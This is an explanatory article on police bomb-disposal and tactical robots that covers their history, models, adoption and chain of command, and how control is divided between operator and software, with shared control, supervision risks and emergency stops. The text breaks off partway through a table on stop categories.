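# Human override and operator control of police robots in standoffs and bomb disposal

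## Police robots and the people who operate them

A police robot is a remotely operated machine that officers send towards a danger so they can stay back from it. The danger is usually a suspected bomb or an armed person who refuses to come out of a building. Bomb squads use robots to examine, move and break apart suspicious objects. Tactical teams, which American police call SWAT teams, use them to search rooms, open doors and carry a voice link to someone inside. Most of these robots are teleoperated, meaning that a person commands each movement from a distance. The operator watches live video from the robot and steers it with an operator control unit, which may be a tablet, a console or a set of joysticks. Some newer robots can also balance, climb stairs or follow a route without a command for each movement.

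Police robots trace back to the British Army in Northern Ireland. In 1972, when car bombs were killing the soldiers sent to defuse them, Lieutenant-Colonel Peter Miller adapted the chassis of a powered garden wheelbarrow so that a team could tow away a suspect vehicle from a distance. The army called the machine Wheelbarrow. Later versions carried cameras and a disrupter, which fires water or a projectile into a suspected bomb to break it apart before it can detonate. The MP Jim Shannon told Parliament that the conflict in Northern Ireland killed 23 bomb-disposal specialists, according to UA.News' *British Army acquires robots for bomb disposal*.

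Police followed within about a decade. Kelly (2025), in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*, cites Robin Murphy, an emeritus professor of computer science at Texas A&M University, as saying that police bomb squads have relied on ground robots since the 1980s and that their use spread in the early 2000s. Several American squads still owned no robot in 2008. That year, Ashley and Payne (2008), in *Using Grant Funds to purchase Robots and Remotely Operated Vehicles*, a bulletin from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), reminded states that from April 1, 2009, an accredited bomb squad would have to own at least one robot to renew its accreditation. Accreditation must be renewed every five years, so every accredited squad needed a robot by the spring of 2014. FEMA encouraged states to spend federal grants on the purchase.

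### The main kinds of robot

The heaviest police robots belong to bomb squads. Remotec, a subsidiary of the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman, makes the Andros family of vehicles, which have a long arm and a gripper, and Police Magazine has also listed the Wheelbarrow among its models. The largest Andros, the FX, weighs about as much as a grand piano, which lets it absorb the recoil of any disrupter, while lighter robots may be limited to recoilless ones. An operator can drive the FX by radio from more than a kilometre away with a clear line of sight, or through 610 metres of fibre-optic cable. These figures come from slides by the reseller OMNITRU, *EOD Response Systems* (EOD stands for explosive ordnance disposal). The slides also describe a smaller Andros, the 272-kilogram Spartan, and its predecessor as the most widely used large robots among American first responders, but give no count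 to support this claim.

A machine of that size is awkward in a hallway and useless in an aeroplane aisle, so police use portable tracked robots in tight spaces. New York's police have two, the PackBot 525 and the smaller Avatar. Both climb stairs and carry cameras and two-way audio. The department's published policy, *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), gives their dimensions.

Throwable robots are even smaller. The Throwbot XT from ReconRobotics consists of little more than two wheels, an axle, a camera and antennae, and an officer can toss it through a window or up a flight of stairs. Officers can use it to look around a room, but it cannot open a door or pick anything up. Police Magazine's *Police Robots on Land and Sea* (2015) reports that officers in Hennepin County, Minnesota, sometimes tie theirs to a rappelling rope so they can pull it back.

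Legged robots are the newest type of police ground robot. Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, can climb stairs, cross rubble and, with an arm fitted, open doors. Murphy told Kelly that its agility sets it apart from wheeled and tracked robots, but she questioned whether the extra mobility justifies the cost and complexity.

| Robot | Kind | Weight | Top speed | Arm or range | Figures from |
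|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andros FX | Large bomb-disposal | 454 kg | 8 km/h | Reaches 208 cm; lifts 57 kg at full stretch | OMNITRU |
| PackBot 525 | Portable tracked | 26 kg | 9.3 km/h | Lifts up to 20 kg | NYPD |
| Avatar | Portable tracked | 11 kg | – | Operates up to about 300 m away | NYPD |
| Throwbot XT | Throwable | 0.5 kg | – | No arm | Police Magazine |
| Spot | Legged | 32 kg | 5.6 km/h | Arm available as an attachment | NYPD |

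Small indoor drones, such as the Lemur from the American company Brinc, do the same scouting from the air. They can reach an upper floor without climbing stairs. But John Ragosa, who operates Spot for the Massachusetts State Police bomb squad, told Kelly that a drone's battery lasts 20 to 30 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for Spot.

A few machines fall outside these groups. Los Angeles police have a 39,000-pound remote-controlled vehicle, the BatCat, with a hydraulic arm that extends up to 50 feet and can lift a car or tear into a building. San Diego's council has accepted a donated armoured loader worth nearly $400,000, the TAC-CAT, which an officer can drive from inside or remotely. Garrick reports in *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT* that the city had already borrowed one for a 31-hour standoff with a gunman.

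### A suspicious-package call

Suppose a cleaner finds an unattended bag with wires showing in an office lobby. Patrol officers empty the building and set up a cordon, and the bomb squad parks beyond the reach of an explosion. A bomb technician warned in Police Magazine that "if you can see the bomb, it can kill you," and for that reason put a good distance at 300 to 900 feet, depending on the size of the device.

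The operator then drives the robot to the bag. For this first trip, American Military University's training checklist *IED Countermeasures* (IED stands for improvised explosive device) recommends using remote methods wherever possible, spending as little time as possible at the device, and bringing a tool that is already loaded. With the disrupter on board from the start, the squad doesn't have to bring the robot back to fit one if the bag turns out to be dangerous.

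The squad next inspects the outside of the bag through the robot's cameras and, if it needs to see more, takes an X-ray. The image helps the technicians judge whether the device is armed and where to aim the disrupter. They reassess how far a blast could reach, adjust the cordon to match, and take their recommendation to the incident commander, the officer in charge of the scene.

If the recommendation is a disrupter shot, the operator lines up the robot and a technician fires by remote command, through a firing circuit that has its own safeguards. Because the shot may set the bomb off, the *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, which the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining wrote for mine-clearance teams, calls for a suitable cordon and evacuation before anyone fires.

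A bag may still be dangerous after the shot bursts it. The Geneva guide recommends a remote check, ideally with a ground robot or a drone, and a waiting period before anyone approaches. The squad may then take what is left to a disposal area or destroy it on the spot. The robot's arm can do some of this work. If the robot cannot manage a step, a technician has to go forward in a bomb suit weighing more than 80 pounds.

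Legged robots can now carry out much of this sequence. In a four-day military trial described in the UK Ministry of Defence's *New robots lead the way in bomb disposal innovation*, robots opened doors, climbed stairs, inspected mock devices and fired disrupters at them. The ministry called the trial a success but did not report in the announcement how many attempts failed.

A routine step in bomb disposal can look alarming to someone who does not know the procedure. In 2026 a bomb-disposal robot worked its way around three white vans near RAF Fairford, an air base in western England, after police arrested five men on suspicion of preparing a terrorist act. Police set a 400-metre cordon, and about 85 households left their homes. NDTV's *UK Police Robot Fires At Vans Near Airbase Used By US* opened by claiming that the robot "went rogue". The article later described the robot firing at the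 van doors to force a way in, which is ordinary work for such a machine, and offered no evidence that it had moved or fired without a command.

### Who decides what

The operator has the narrowest job, which is to drive the robot, work its arm and report what the cameras show. On bomb calls, the operator is normally also a bomb technician. Dow estimates in *‘You need to do what?’* that the United States has about 2,400 bomb technicians. They qualify through a six-week course at the FBI's Hazardous Devices School in Alabama, which Siskiyou County's *Bomb Squad* page describes as the country's only facility for certifying public safety bomb technicians.

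Those technicians often operate robots for other teams. The New Hampshire State Police bomb squad brings its PackBots to SWAT operations and runs them there because an inexperienced operator can take twice as long to finish the job, its commander, Jeffrey Dade, told Police Magazine. The City of Phoenix says it instead trained its tactical unit and Spot operators together for several months before the first real call.

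The technicians choose the method for making a device safe. They report to the bomb squad commander. Some agencies also have a duty officer, which at the Maryland State Fire Marshal is the technician who takes the first call and advises on it. The incident commander is responsible for everything else at the scene, including evacuations, roads and the other emergency services. Friction between the squad and senior officers is common. Dow, a bomb technician in Tacoma, Washington, takes his title from the reaction of senior officers who hear for the first time that the squad wants to clear an airport terminal or set off a charge in a residential street. He argues for a protocol that lets the squad commander act while keeping superiors informed. His argument from expertise is fair, since few police chiefs have ever handled a bomb, but the protocol also leaves the judgement with the people whose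 methods a chief might want to question.

A standoff also involves a negotiator, who talks to the person inside, sometimes through the robot's speaker and microphone, and a tactical commander, who directs the SWAT team and plans any entry. Either of them may want the robot, for different purposes and at different times, so someone has to decide whether to send it in. Under NYPD policy, a supervisor in the Emergency Services Unit or the Technical Assistance Response Unit makes that decision. The operator stays at the scene and is responsible for safety around the robot, and the department logs the names of the operator and the person who authorised its use.

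### Adoption up to November 2026

Boston Dynamics told Kelly in November 2025 that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using its Spot robot. The company said roughly 2,000 Spots were in use worldwide, most of them in industry. These figures come from the manufacturer, cover only one model, and do not show how often any team deploys the robot.

Purchase records are more reliable, and they show how much add-on equipment raises Spot's price. The robot starts at about $100,000. Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 each for two, including add-ons. Portland, Oregon, bought one in November 2024 with about $150,000 in FEMA grant money, according to KYKN's *Portland Police Agencies Introduce Advanced 4-Legged Robot* (2025). DroneXL (2026) reported that Wichita, Kansas, was paying $650,000 for two fully equipped units in March 2026. New York gave up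 its lease in 2021 after a public backlash over cost and surveillance, then brought the robot back two years later and bought two.

Federal agencies are also buying robots. In September, Terpstra (2026) reported in *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a contract to use Spot to search hazardous places such as tunnels at the Mexican border. ICE had also recently spent around $78,000 on a robot from the Canadian company Icor that does similar work and can release smoke.

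The Department of Homeland Security surveyed 22 ground robots for emergency services and field-tested three, the PackBot 525 and two legged robots, Spot and the Vision 60. *Assessing Equipment for First Responders* (2026), from PNNL, the national laboratory that helped run the trial, lists the scenarios as a chemical incident, a search for victims and a medical emergency. The trial did not include a bomb call or an armed standoff. A later trial in El Paso, hosted by ICE's investigations arm, was closer to police work. Responders tried the Cerberus, a robot that Radeco builds on Spot, in tactical and bomb-squad scenarios, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Evaluates MANET Systems and Unmanned Ground Vehicles*.

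Seattle's purchase is the most recent and among the best documented. In November 2026 the city's police presented a Spot for their Arson/Bomb Squad, which already had five tracked robots. Some of the squad's existing robots are nearly 20 years old, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026). Police say technicians can operate the new one from up to a mile away. The purchase cost just over $362,000 in total, including about $3,000 in staff costs, according to city records cited in *Seattle Police's $360K Robot Dog Raises Questions About Spending and Surveillance* (2026) by The Seattle Focal, a small local outlet. A FEMA grant covered three quarters of the cost of a larger equipment package that included the robot.

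Accounts differ on whether the city council approved the grant before or after the city finished its review. KIRO 7, citing the police, reports that the council approved it in April after a review of privacy and security. The Seattle Focal reports that the council voted on April 14 without discussing the robot, and that the city's technology department finished its review three days later.

The robot's likely workload is also hard to judge. Seattle Police Foundation's *Arson Bomb Squad Robot* page, part of an appeal for an earlier robot, puts the squad's load at about 200 chemical, biological or explosive incidents a year. Dispatch data in The Seattle Focal show 53 reports of explosions and bomb threats in 2026 up to October, down from 73 in the same months of 2025, and neither of the year's two "critical" bomb threats involved an explosive. The two sources count different things, so both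 may be accurate. Police have not published how often they have used the new robot, though a second is already on the way.

### Three separate questions

Seattle police responded to public unease by saying that their Spot robot cannot carry weapons and does not use AI to make its own decisions, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026). In Police1's *On-demand webinar*, Boston Dynamics promotes a kit for mounting a water disrupter on Spot, so the first assurance depends on what counts as a weapon. The second is about who commands the robot, which is only part of what people mean when they ask whether a police robot is under human control.

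How well an operator can command a police robot depends on the controls, the video and how much of the work the software does. A robot that responds perfectly to its joystick may still be hard to stop if the radio link drops or an arm jams against a door. Control over the robot also does not establish whether the decision to use it is sound. In Dallas in 2016, police killed a gunman with an explosive that a teleoperated robot carried to him, and the operator's ability to steer and stop the robot could not settle whether they should have done so.

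## How control is divided between operator and robot

The division of control between operator and robot can differ from one function to another. A police robot may keep its own balance, leave the steering to an officer and share control with the officer when opening a door. Describing how far a person controls the robot therefore requires looking at what the operator and the software each do for every function. Seattle police do not make this distinction when they say that their robot does not make its own decisions, which treats control as a property of the whole machine.

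### Levels and stages

The oldest widely used way to describe autonomy is a single scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out the best-known one while studying how people could work underwater vehicles and their arms from a distance. It has ten levels, which later researchers usually give in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
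|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one action |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
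| 10 | Decides and acts alone, whatever the person does |

For a police operator, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. At level 5 the robot does nothing until the person agrees, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. If a radio call distracts the operator for ten seconds while the robot's arm is at a closed door, the robot may open the door in that time at level 6, but not at level 5.

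A single number is a poor description of the level of automation in a robot that does many things at once. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. For example, a robot gathers information when its thermal camera picks up a warm patch behind the sofa in a dark living room. If software outlines the patch and labels it as a person, it has done part of the analysis. Whether to drive closer is a decision, and driving there is the action. A police department could automate the labelling heavily and still leave the decision entirely to the operator.

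Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. They proposed judging each choice mainly by its effect on the operator's mental workload, complacency, skill and situation awareness, which means knowing where the robot is, what is around it and what is likely to happen next. Their secondary criteria were the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action, though these are surely just as important when a robot has its gripper on a suspected bomb.

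### What Spot does for itself

An operator driving an ordinary tracked robot controls its tracks fairly directly. Spot has another layer of software between the operator and its legs. In a 2024 webinar for police agencies, Boston Dynamics said that operators give Spot high-level commands and the robot constantly adjusts for its own balance, the friction of the floor and the ground ahead. It uses five cameras to choose where to put each foot.

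No operator could balance Spot from a tablet. The robot has twelve leg joints, far more than a pair of joysticks can command at once, and it has very little time to recover once it starts to tip. A crude model treats the robot as a weight balanced half a metre above its feet. A small lean then grows in proportion to cosh(t/τ), which soon rises almost exponentially. In this formula, t is the time since the lean began and τ = √(h/g), where h is the height of the weight and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With h = 0.5 m, τ is about 0.23 seconds, so the lean more than quadruples in half a second. If the video and the returning command together take that long, the operator's correction arrives too late to help.

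According to Boston Dynamics' documentation for programmers, *Robot Services*, the software divides the area around the robot into a grid and estimates the height of each square. A second grid marks the squares where the robot cannot step, and a third gives the distance to the nearest obstacle. Walls count as obstacles, and so do platforms more than 40 centimetres high.

When the operator pushes the joystick forward, the robot receives a direction and a speed, and its software works out the steps. If something blocks the way, the robot walks around it, and the software chooses which side to pass on. That choice could matter in a room where someone is lying on the floor. The software may also miss hazards that an officer would recognise. The NYPD policy lists cords among the things that can make its robots fall, and a tripwire could pose a similar risk.

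Control on stairs is divided in much the same way. Operators once had to select a special mode, but since a software update, the robot detects stairs by itself, lines itself up and climbs while the operator holds the joystick forward.

The operator hands over more control when the robot opens a door. They choose "open door" from a menu, point to the handle on the screen and answer a few questions about how to approach it. From then on, Boston Dynamics says, the operator's hands are "completely off" the controls. The robot turns the handle, wedges a foot against the door to stop it swinging shut, moves its arm around the edge and walks through. The company says this can take as little as 15 seconds. In this case the person chooses the action and the computer works out the details, which does not fit neatly anywhere on the ten-level scale because most of its levels describe a computer proposing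 actions for a person to approve.

To pick something up, the operator points to the object and chooses a grip, with the fingertips or the whole gripper, and the robot works out how to reach it. The operator can then select a ready-made action, such as carrying, dragging, twisting or pulling, or control the arm manually.

Spot can also follow a route that someone has mapped beforehand. It can find its starting position on the map by looking for printed square markers, similar to QR codes, whose locations it has on record. This is useful in a factory that wants the same gauges inspected every night, but much less useful to a SWAT team outside a house that no robot has entered before.

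Sorting these functions by stage gives a more useful picture than any single level would:

| Function | Gathering and analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance and footing | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Climbing stairs | Robot detects the stairs | Operator | Robot |
| Passing an obstacle | Robot | Operator sets the direction; robot picks the way around | Robot |
| Opening a door | Operator points out the handle; robot locates it | Operator | Robot |
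| Moving the arm by hand | Operator, from the video | Operator | Operator directs each movement |
| Following a mapped route | Robot | Operator picks the route | Robot |

When one of the robot's automatic functions fails, the operator may be unable to perform it manually. Lieutenant Francis Rego, a commander of the Miami-Dade police SWAT team, described such a case at the webinar. A barricaded woman had poured liquid detergent over a tiled living-room floor. Spot fell several times and got up each time but made no progress, so the team withdrew it. An officer with a joystick could have tried another way in but could not correct the robot's footing. Boston Dynamics later changed the walking software, and Rego said the problem was solved. However, he was speaking at the manufacturer's own event and gave no example of the robot crossing such a floor on a later call.

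### "Operated manually" in New York

The NYPD policy states under the heading "Autonomous Operation" that its tactical robots "are operated manually by trained NYPD personnel". This is probably close to literally true of two of the three robots it covers, the tracked PackBot and Avatar. It is not true of the third, the department's Spot, which it calls Digidog, because officers do not control where the robot places its feet.

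An officer handles the deciding stage, but the software largely handles the acting stage. The department could fairly reply that "manually" refers to who is in charge, since a trained officer chooses where the robot goes, watches the video and stays responsible for it throughout. The policy's warning that "unexpected lateral movements" may happen in rare circumstances hints at the software's role. Boston Dynamics describes Spot shuffling sideways to stay upright when someone pushes it, a movement that no operator commands.

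New York's policy states that an officer operates the arm manually, directing each movement from live video. Boston Dynamics sells the same robot with automated grasping and door opening. That description could still be true if officers choose not to use those functions, but the policy does not state that the department has disabled or forbidden them. It would be more accurate to say that an officer chooses where the robot goes and what it handles, while software places its feet, steers it around obstacles and, if the department allows it, opens the door the officer has picked.

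### Why operators hand work over

Much of the reason is that operators see so little. The NYPD lists restricted camera angles, poor lighting, video link faults and a tendency to get tangled in debris as common limitations of ground robots. A camera mounted near the floor shows what is directly ahead but may miss a chair leg beside the rear track. The picture is also flat, so an operator trying to close a gripper around a bag handle has to use shadows, relative size or another camera to judge how far away the handle is.

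More cameras help, but they also give the operator more to watch. Spot's tablet shows a 360-degree view at the bottom of the screen and the picture from a 30x zoom camera above it. Tapping a point in the wide view turns the zoom camera towards it. The design is sensible, but one person still has to combine two pictures while steering.

Workload is another reason. Rego said that the older robots took many hours of training because the operator had to control everything they did, especially with the arm. In his experience, they sometimes took 30 minutes to an hour to clear a single-storey house. Spot once went through every room of an apartment in less than six minutes. The buildings and the amount of clutter differed, so these figures do not measure how much time the automation saves, but it plausibly saves some.

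Darvish, Penco and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey, *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots*, that long distances and poor networks can delay information, lose parts of it or limit how much gets through. Delay makes the robot harder to control because the operator reacts to a scene that has already changed, and the robot receives that reaction later still.

The cost is easy to work out. If t_video is the time the picture takes to reach the operator, t_reaction the time the operator takes to respond and t_command the time the command takes to reach the robot, a robot moving at speed v will travel

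d = v · (t_video + t_reaction + t_command)

before it even begins to brake. At top speed, a PackBot moves at 2.6 metres per second. If the picture and the command take half a second between them, the robot covers 1.3 metres in that time, which is more than its own length. An operator who needs another half a second to react doubles the distance to 2.6 metres. The half-second is an illustration, since the real delay depends on the radio, the building and the video equipment.

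Driving slowly reduces the distance a robot travels during a signal delay. At half a metre per second, it moves only 25 centimetres in half a second. But driving slowly also prolongs the operation and does not improve a poor picture. This is why designers give the robot some ability to react by itself. Its sensors are at the scene, so it can respond to an obstacle without waiting for a signal to travel to the operator and back.

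### Blending two sets of commands

One way to combine the robot's reactions with the operator's intentions is shared control, in which the software adjusts the commands on their way to the motors. The simplest version is a weighted average:

u = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_robot

Here u is the command sent to the motors, u_human is the operator's command and u_robot is the software's. The weight α runs from 0, which is pure teleoperation, to 1, where the operator's command has no effect. Suppose α is 0.3, the operator commands 1.0 metre per second and the software, detecting something ahead, commands 0. The robot moves at 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 metres per second. A second calculation of the same kind sets the turning speed.

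Pappas, Chiou and colleagues (2020), in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested such a blend with α at 0.5, giving operator and software equal weight. Their software adapts VFH+, an older method for steering a robot around obstacles. A laser scanner measures the distance to nearby objects, which the software records on a grid of 60 by 60 squares, each 10 centimetres across. The software enlarges every obstacle to allow for the robot's size and a safety margin, then calculates how blocked each direction is. The remaining gaps are the possible ways forward. In a narrow gap the only option is the centre line, while in a wide one the options include a path near either edge. The software scores each option and selects the best.

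The original method needs a destination. Pappas and colleagues replaced the destination with "straight ahead", so the software turns the robot only to avoid obstacles and the operator still decides where to go. This suits searches, where the destination isn't known in advance.

Three expert operators then drove a simulated wheeled robot across a disaster site about 24 metres square. Each made eight runs, alternating between ordinary teleoperation and the blend. The researchers delayed every command by one second and cut the video to 2.5 frames per second. A PackBot at top speed would travel about a metre between frames. Before each run, they also placed extra obstacles at random without telling the operator where.

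With the blend, the average run took 158.3 seconds instead of 205.1. Collisions fell by about 91%, from an average of 2.8 per run to 0.25. The paper reports 120% fewer collisions, which is impossible because a count cannot fall by more than 100%.

The operators' mistakes help explain the difference. Those driving without help tried to move a little, stop and wait for the picture to catch up, but they often failed to anticipate a command's effect and added another to correct it. By the time they saw the combined result, the robot had turned too far and they had to steer back. This weaving caused collisions even in straight corridors. With the blend, operators only had to indicate a general direction, and the software made the small corrections without the delay.

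The improvement is large enough to deserve attention, but it was measured in only three operators. The statistical test counted twelve pairs of runs as independent, although each operator supplied four of them, so it gives little idea of how a fourth operator would do. The robot was simulated, and its radio link never failed. The researchers compared the two methods only with the delay, so a bomb technician driving through a good fibre-optic cable might gain much less.

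### When help becomes resistance

The weighted average can also work against the operator. Suppose the operator commands 1.0 metre per second forwards and the software commands the same speed backwards. The robot's forward velocity is then 1 − 2α metres per second. It moves forwards at 0.4 metres per second when α is 0.3, stands still when α is 0.5, and reverses away from the operator's destination when α is higher.

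Blending two steering commands can cause a collision that either command alone would have avoided. If the operator turns left to avoid a chair and the software turns right just as sharply, an even blend sends the robot straight into the chair. Blending can also keep the robot moving when the software commands a stop. In the earlier example, the robot still moved towards the obstacle at 0.7 metres per second.

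Pappas and colleagues noticed no such conflicts. Their operators largely felt that the robot was steering itself, which the researchers took as a good sign, though they described the evidence as anecdotal. Their interpretation is reasonable for an open course with scattered obstacles. But police robots often have to push doors, shove clothes aside and lift the flap of a bag, and software that treats every contact as a collision would interfere with these tasks.

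Doorways have long been a problem. Pappas and colleagues describe an earlier wheelchair system that overrode any unsafe command and so could not pass through a narrow opening unless the user switched to a separate mode. They had a milder form of the problem with their own robot. Its radius was about 530 millimetres, but the software steered better in narrow corridors when they entered a radius of 400 millimetres and then added a small margin, so that it required less clearance and the robot could fit.

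A fixed value of α is therefore unlikely to suit a whole police call. Pappas and colleagues suggest giving the operator more weight in tight spaces or when the robot is stuck, and the software more weight when the operator is overloaded or the link is poor. They thought a human share of 0.3 to 0.7 was workable, again from informal observation. But if the weight changes during a call, the same push on the joystick will move the robot differently at different times. An operator can tolerate this only if the screen shows the current setting and a single action restores full manual steering.

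The alternative is traded control, in which the person and the software take turns commanding the robot. Spot's door opening works this way. Traded control makes it clearer who is in command, but a person who has handed over control is no longer in touch with what the robot is doing. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) debates the same choice for cars. Unlike a driver, who can feel the car turn, a robot operator behind a cordon has only the screen and whatever feedback the controls give.

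Controls that push back against the operator's hand could restore some of that feeling. In *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, Bernard (2025) asked 20 people to steer simulated drone teams with a force-feedback handle. When they steered a single lead drone, the feedback significantly shortened the task. When they pulled several drones along through a virtual anchor point, they rated their control as more effective with feedback, but their times did not differ significantly. A joystick that stiffened whenever the operator's command conflicted with the software's would let a police operator feel the conflict at once. This extrapolates from simulated drones, and a bomb squad would want to test it on a robot arm first.

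### A trial of assisted arms

Robot arms are harder to assist than wheels because the robot has to touch the object without knocking it over. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from a University of Hong Kong trial in which 30 people operated a pair of robot arms while watching through a camera. They put blocks in a cup, placed test tubes in a rack and, in the last task, held a tube with one arm while inserting a block with the other.

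The participants were in three groups of ten. One group controlled the robot manually. The other two had software that could temporarily take over one arm, find the target with an overhead camera and move the gripper towards it while the operator controlled the other arm. The software did not take over if the target's last known position was out of date or if it could find no workable path. In one assisted group, it took over according to geometric rules. In the other, it took over when it detected a second of continuous signs of frustration, stress, sadness or tiredness in the operator's face, pulse and arm movements.

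On the test-tube task, which was the hardest, the manual group completed 53% of the work on average and took 155 seconds. The group with geometric assistance completed 57% in 134 seconds, and the group with emotion-based assistance completed 40% in 140 seconds. The paper describes task performance as comparable, which overstates how well the emotion-based system did.

Its more favourable results concern how people felt. When participants reviewed recordings of themselves, those with emotion-based help labelled 79% of the marked moments as focused or happy, against 57% in the manual group. They also rated their overall sense of control 7.4 out of 10, compared with 5.8 in the manual group. But the software's estimate of a person's state matched that person's label only about 26% of the time, so it is hard to credit the improvement to well-timed help. With ten people in each group, individual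 differences may also explain some of it.

The finding most relevant to police comes from the first and simplest task, where the manual group rated its mental workload at 4.3 out of 10 and the assisted groups rated theirs at 5.9 and 6.2. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of learning how the assistance behaves. A bomb technician should learn this before using the robot on a live device. None of the tasks involved explosives, so the trial did not measure how much assistance would help or hinder a render-safe procedure, the bomb squad's term for disabling a device.

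### The cost of only watching

When software controls the robot, the operator supervises and may notice trouble late. An operator who is steering can feel that something is wrong when the robot does not respond as expected, but a supervisor has to see the problem on the screen, work out what the robot was trying to do and then take over. This might take two extra seconds, in which Spot covers about three metres at top speed.

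The problem occurred in a minor form in the Hong Kong trial. The screen displayed a message when assistance was due to begin, but participants were concentrating so hard on the camera picture that they missed it. Some then briefly worked against an arm that had started to move by itself, even though the handle in their hand also moved, which was meant to alert them. The conflicts were minor, but the participants were in a quiet laboratory with nothing to look at except the task, while an operator at a standoff may also be listening to a negotiator and two radio channels.

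Operators can also become complacent over time. An operator who has watched Spot open fifty training doors without a mistake has good reason to relax, and may look away during the next one. Manual skill can fade too. Officers who always use the automatic door function get little practice at working a handle by joystick, which they will need to do when the robot fails to recognise the handle or someone has tied it shut. Rego said that his operators run Spot for at least four hours a week, including on obstacle courses that they set for one another. Such practice preserves manual skill only if they do some of it with the automatic functions off.

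One reply to these worries is that the theory may not describe real operators very well. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to the automation researcher David Kaber, agreed that models of automation levels may fail to describe how people behave in complex systems. They wanted research to move from constrained, artificial settings towards the problems faced by designers of real systems. This is a good reason not to assume that a police operator will lose concentration just because a model predicts it, and to be equally cautious about the benefits measured in simulators, including the 91% fall in collisions.

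Another reply is that manual driving also takes attention. An operator who is busy steering a tracked robot around furniture cannot study the room for a weapon or a wire. If the robot avoids obstacles on its own, the operator can concentrate on the camera image. Pappas and colleagues saw their operators tire during unassisted runs and thought fatigue contributed to the collisions.

Police teams can also have more people watch the robot's video. Miami-Dade sends it to the command post, where commanders who are not driving may notice something the operator has missed. Only the operator has the controls, so the commanders have to radio a warning, which takes time.

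The seriousness of the problem depends on how long a function runs unattended and what it could do in that time. Automatic footing carries little risk, since no operator could do better and a fall is obvious. A door that the robot takes 15 seconds to open automatically is a greater concern, because someone may be standing behind it. A long automatic route through an occupied building would be the greatest concern, since the operator would have nothing to do until something went wrong.

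An operator might not notice some failures in the robot's automation. Boston Dynamics' tablet application warns the operator when one of the robot's cameras develops a fault, because the fault can badly affect how the robot finds its footing. The operator may still be seeing clear video from a different camera.

### Learned behaviour and language models

Spot's automatic functions carry out a choice that the operator has just made. Researchers are now building assistance systems that infer what the operator wants. Liang and colleagues describe a system by Tao and colleagues that learns to assist from simulated arm movements, then refines what it has learned as people use it. Such a system may adapt to a particular operator's habits. Its behavior may also change over time, and a bomb squad would have to decide whether a technician who qualified on an earlier version is still qualified to operate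 it.

In a related project, a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, selects the control mode for a robot arm based on the context of the task. A joystick has too few directions to command every joint at once, so operators otherwise have to switch between modes themselves. Pushing forward may extend the arm in one mode and rotate the wrist in another. With the model selecting the mode, the person still commands every movement, which might satisfy a policy requiring manual operation. But if the model switches at the wrong moment, a push meant to extend the arm rotates the wrist instead, which could be dangerous when the gripper is on a suspicious bag.

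A language model could also make more of the decisions. An officer might say "look behind the sofa", and the model would turn the sentence into a series of movements. Spot's programming interface could support this. According to its developer documentation, outside software with the right permissions can tell the robot to stand, walk to a position or move at a given speed, while the robot handles its own balance. Outside software can also add objects to the robot's record of its surroundings. These features are not evidence that any police force uses Spot this way.

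On the ten-level scale, the system is at level 5 if the model displays its plan and waits for approval, and at level 7 if the robot starts walking and reports as it goes. Even at level 5, approval is useful only to the extent that the operator understands the plan. "Look behind the sofa" does not specify which side to approach from or how close to come to the person hiding there, and an officer who approves the plan may not have thought about either.

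In 2023 Darvish and colleagues wrote that fully autonomous robots were still far from behaving competently, physically or socially, and that teleoperation was the most reasonable way to put a robot in a worker's place. The field is moving quickly, so their assessment of what autonomous robots can do needs rechecking each year. For police work, the gap between how a robot performs in a demonstration and how it performs on a real call is more important.

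Boston Dynamics and its police customers say that a robot officers already use can place its feet, climb stairs, grasp objects and open doors automatically. The evidence for the more ambitious forms of help discussed here comes from simulators and laboratory tests. Police considering them should ask for trials that count wrong movements as well as completed tasks, because a mistake that is easy to recover from in a laboratory may not be in a standoff or bomb disposal.

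## Stopping a robot, taking it over and losing contact with it

An operator who sees a robot make a wrong movement can stop it where it is or take it over, replacing the software's commands with their own so that the robot keeps moving under their control. Both usually depend on a working link between the operator control unit and the robot. If the link fails, the robot follows a lost-contact behaviour that someone chose before the call.

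Suppose Spot opens a bedroom door and starts to walk in while a negotiator is still talking to the man inside. The operator can stop the robot, which leaves it in the doorway, or take over and back it out. If the link drops, the robot may sit down where it is or walk back along the hall, depending on a setting in the tablet's menu. Boston Dynamics publishes Spot's manuals and programming documentation, so outsiders can study each of these outcomes in some detail.

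### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the motor power. A Category 0 stop cuts the power at once and lets the machine coast or fall. A Category 1 stop slows the machine under control and cuts the power once it is still. A Category 2 stop leaves the power on while the control system monitors that the robot keeps its position, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, which covers factory arms. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only Categories 0 and 1, since a machine with live motors could start moving again.

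| Stop category | Motor power | Nearest equivalent on Spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | The robot drops to the floor |
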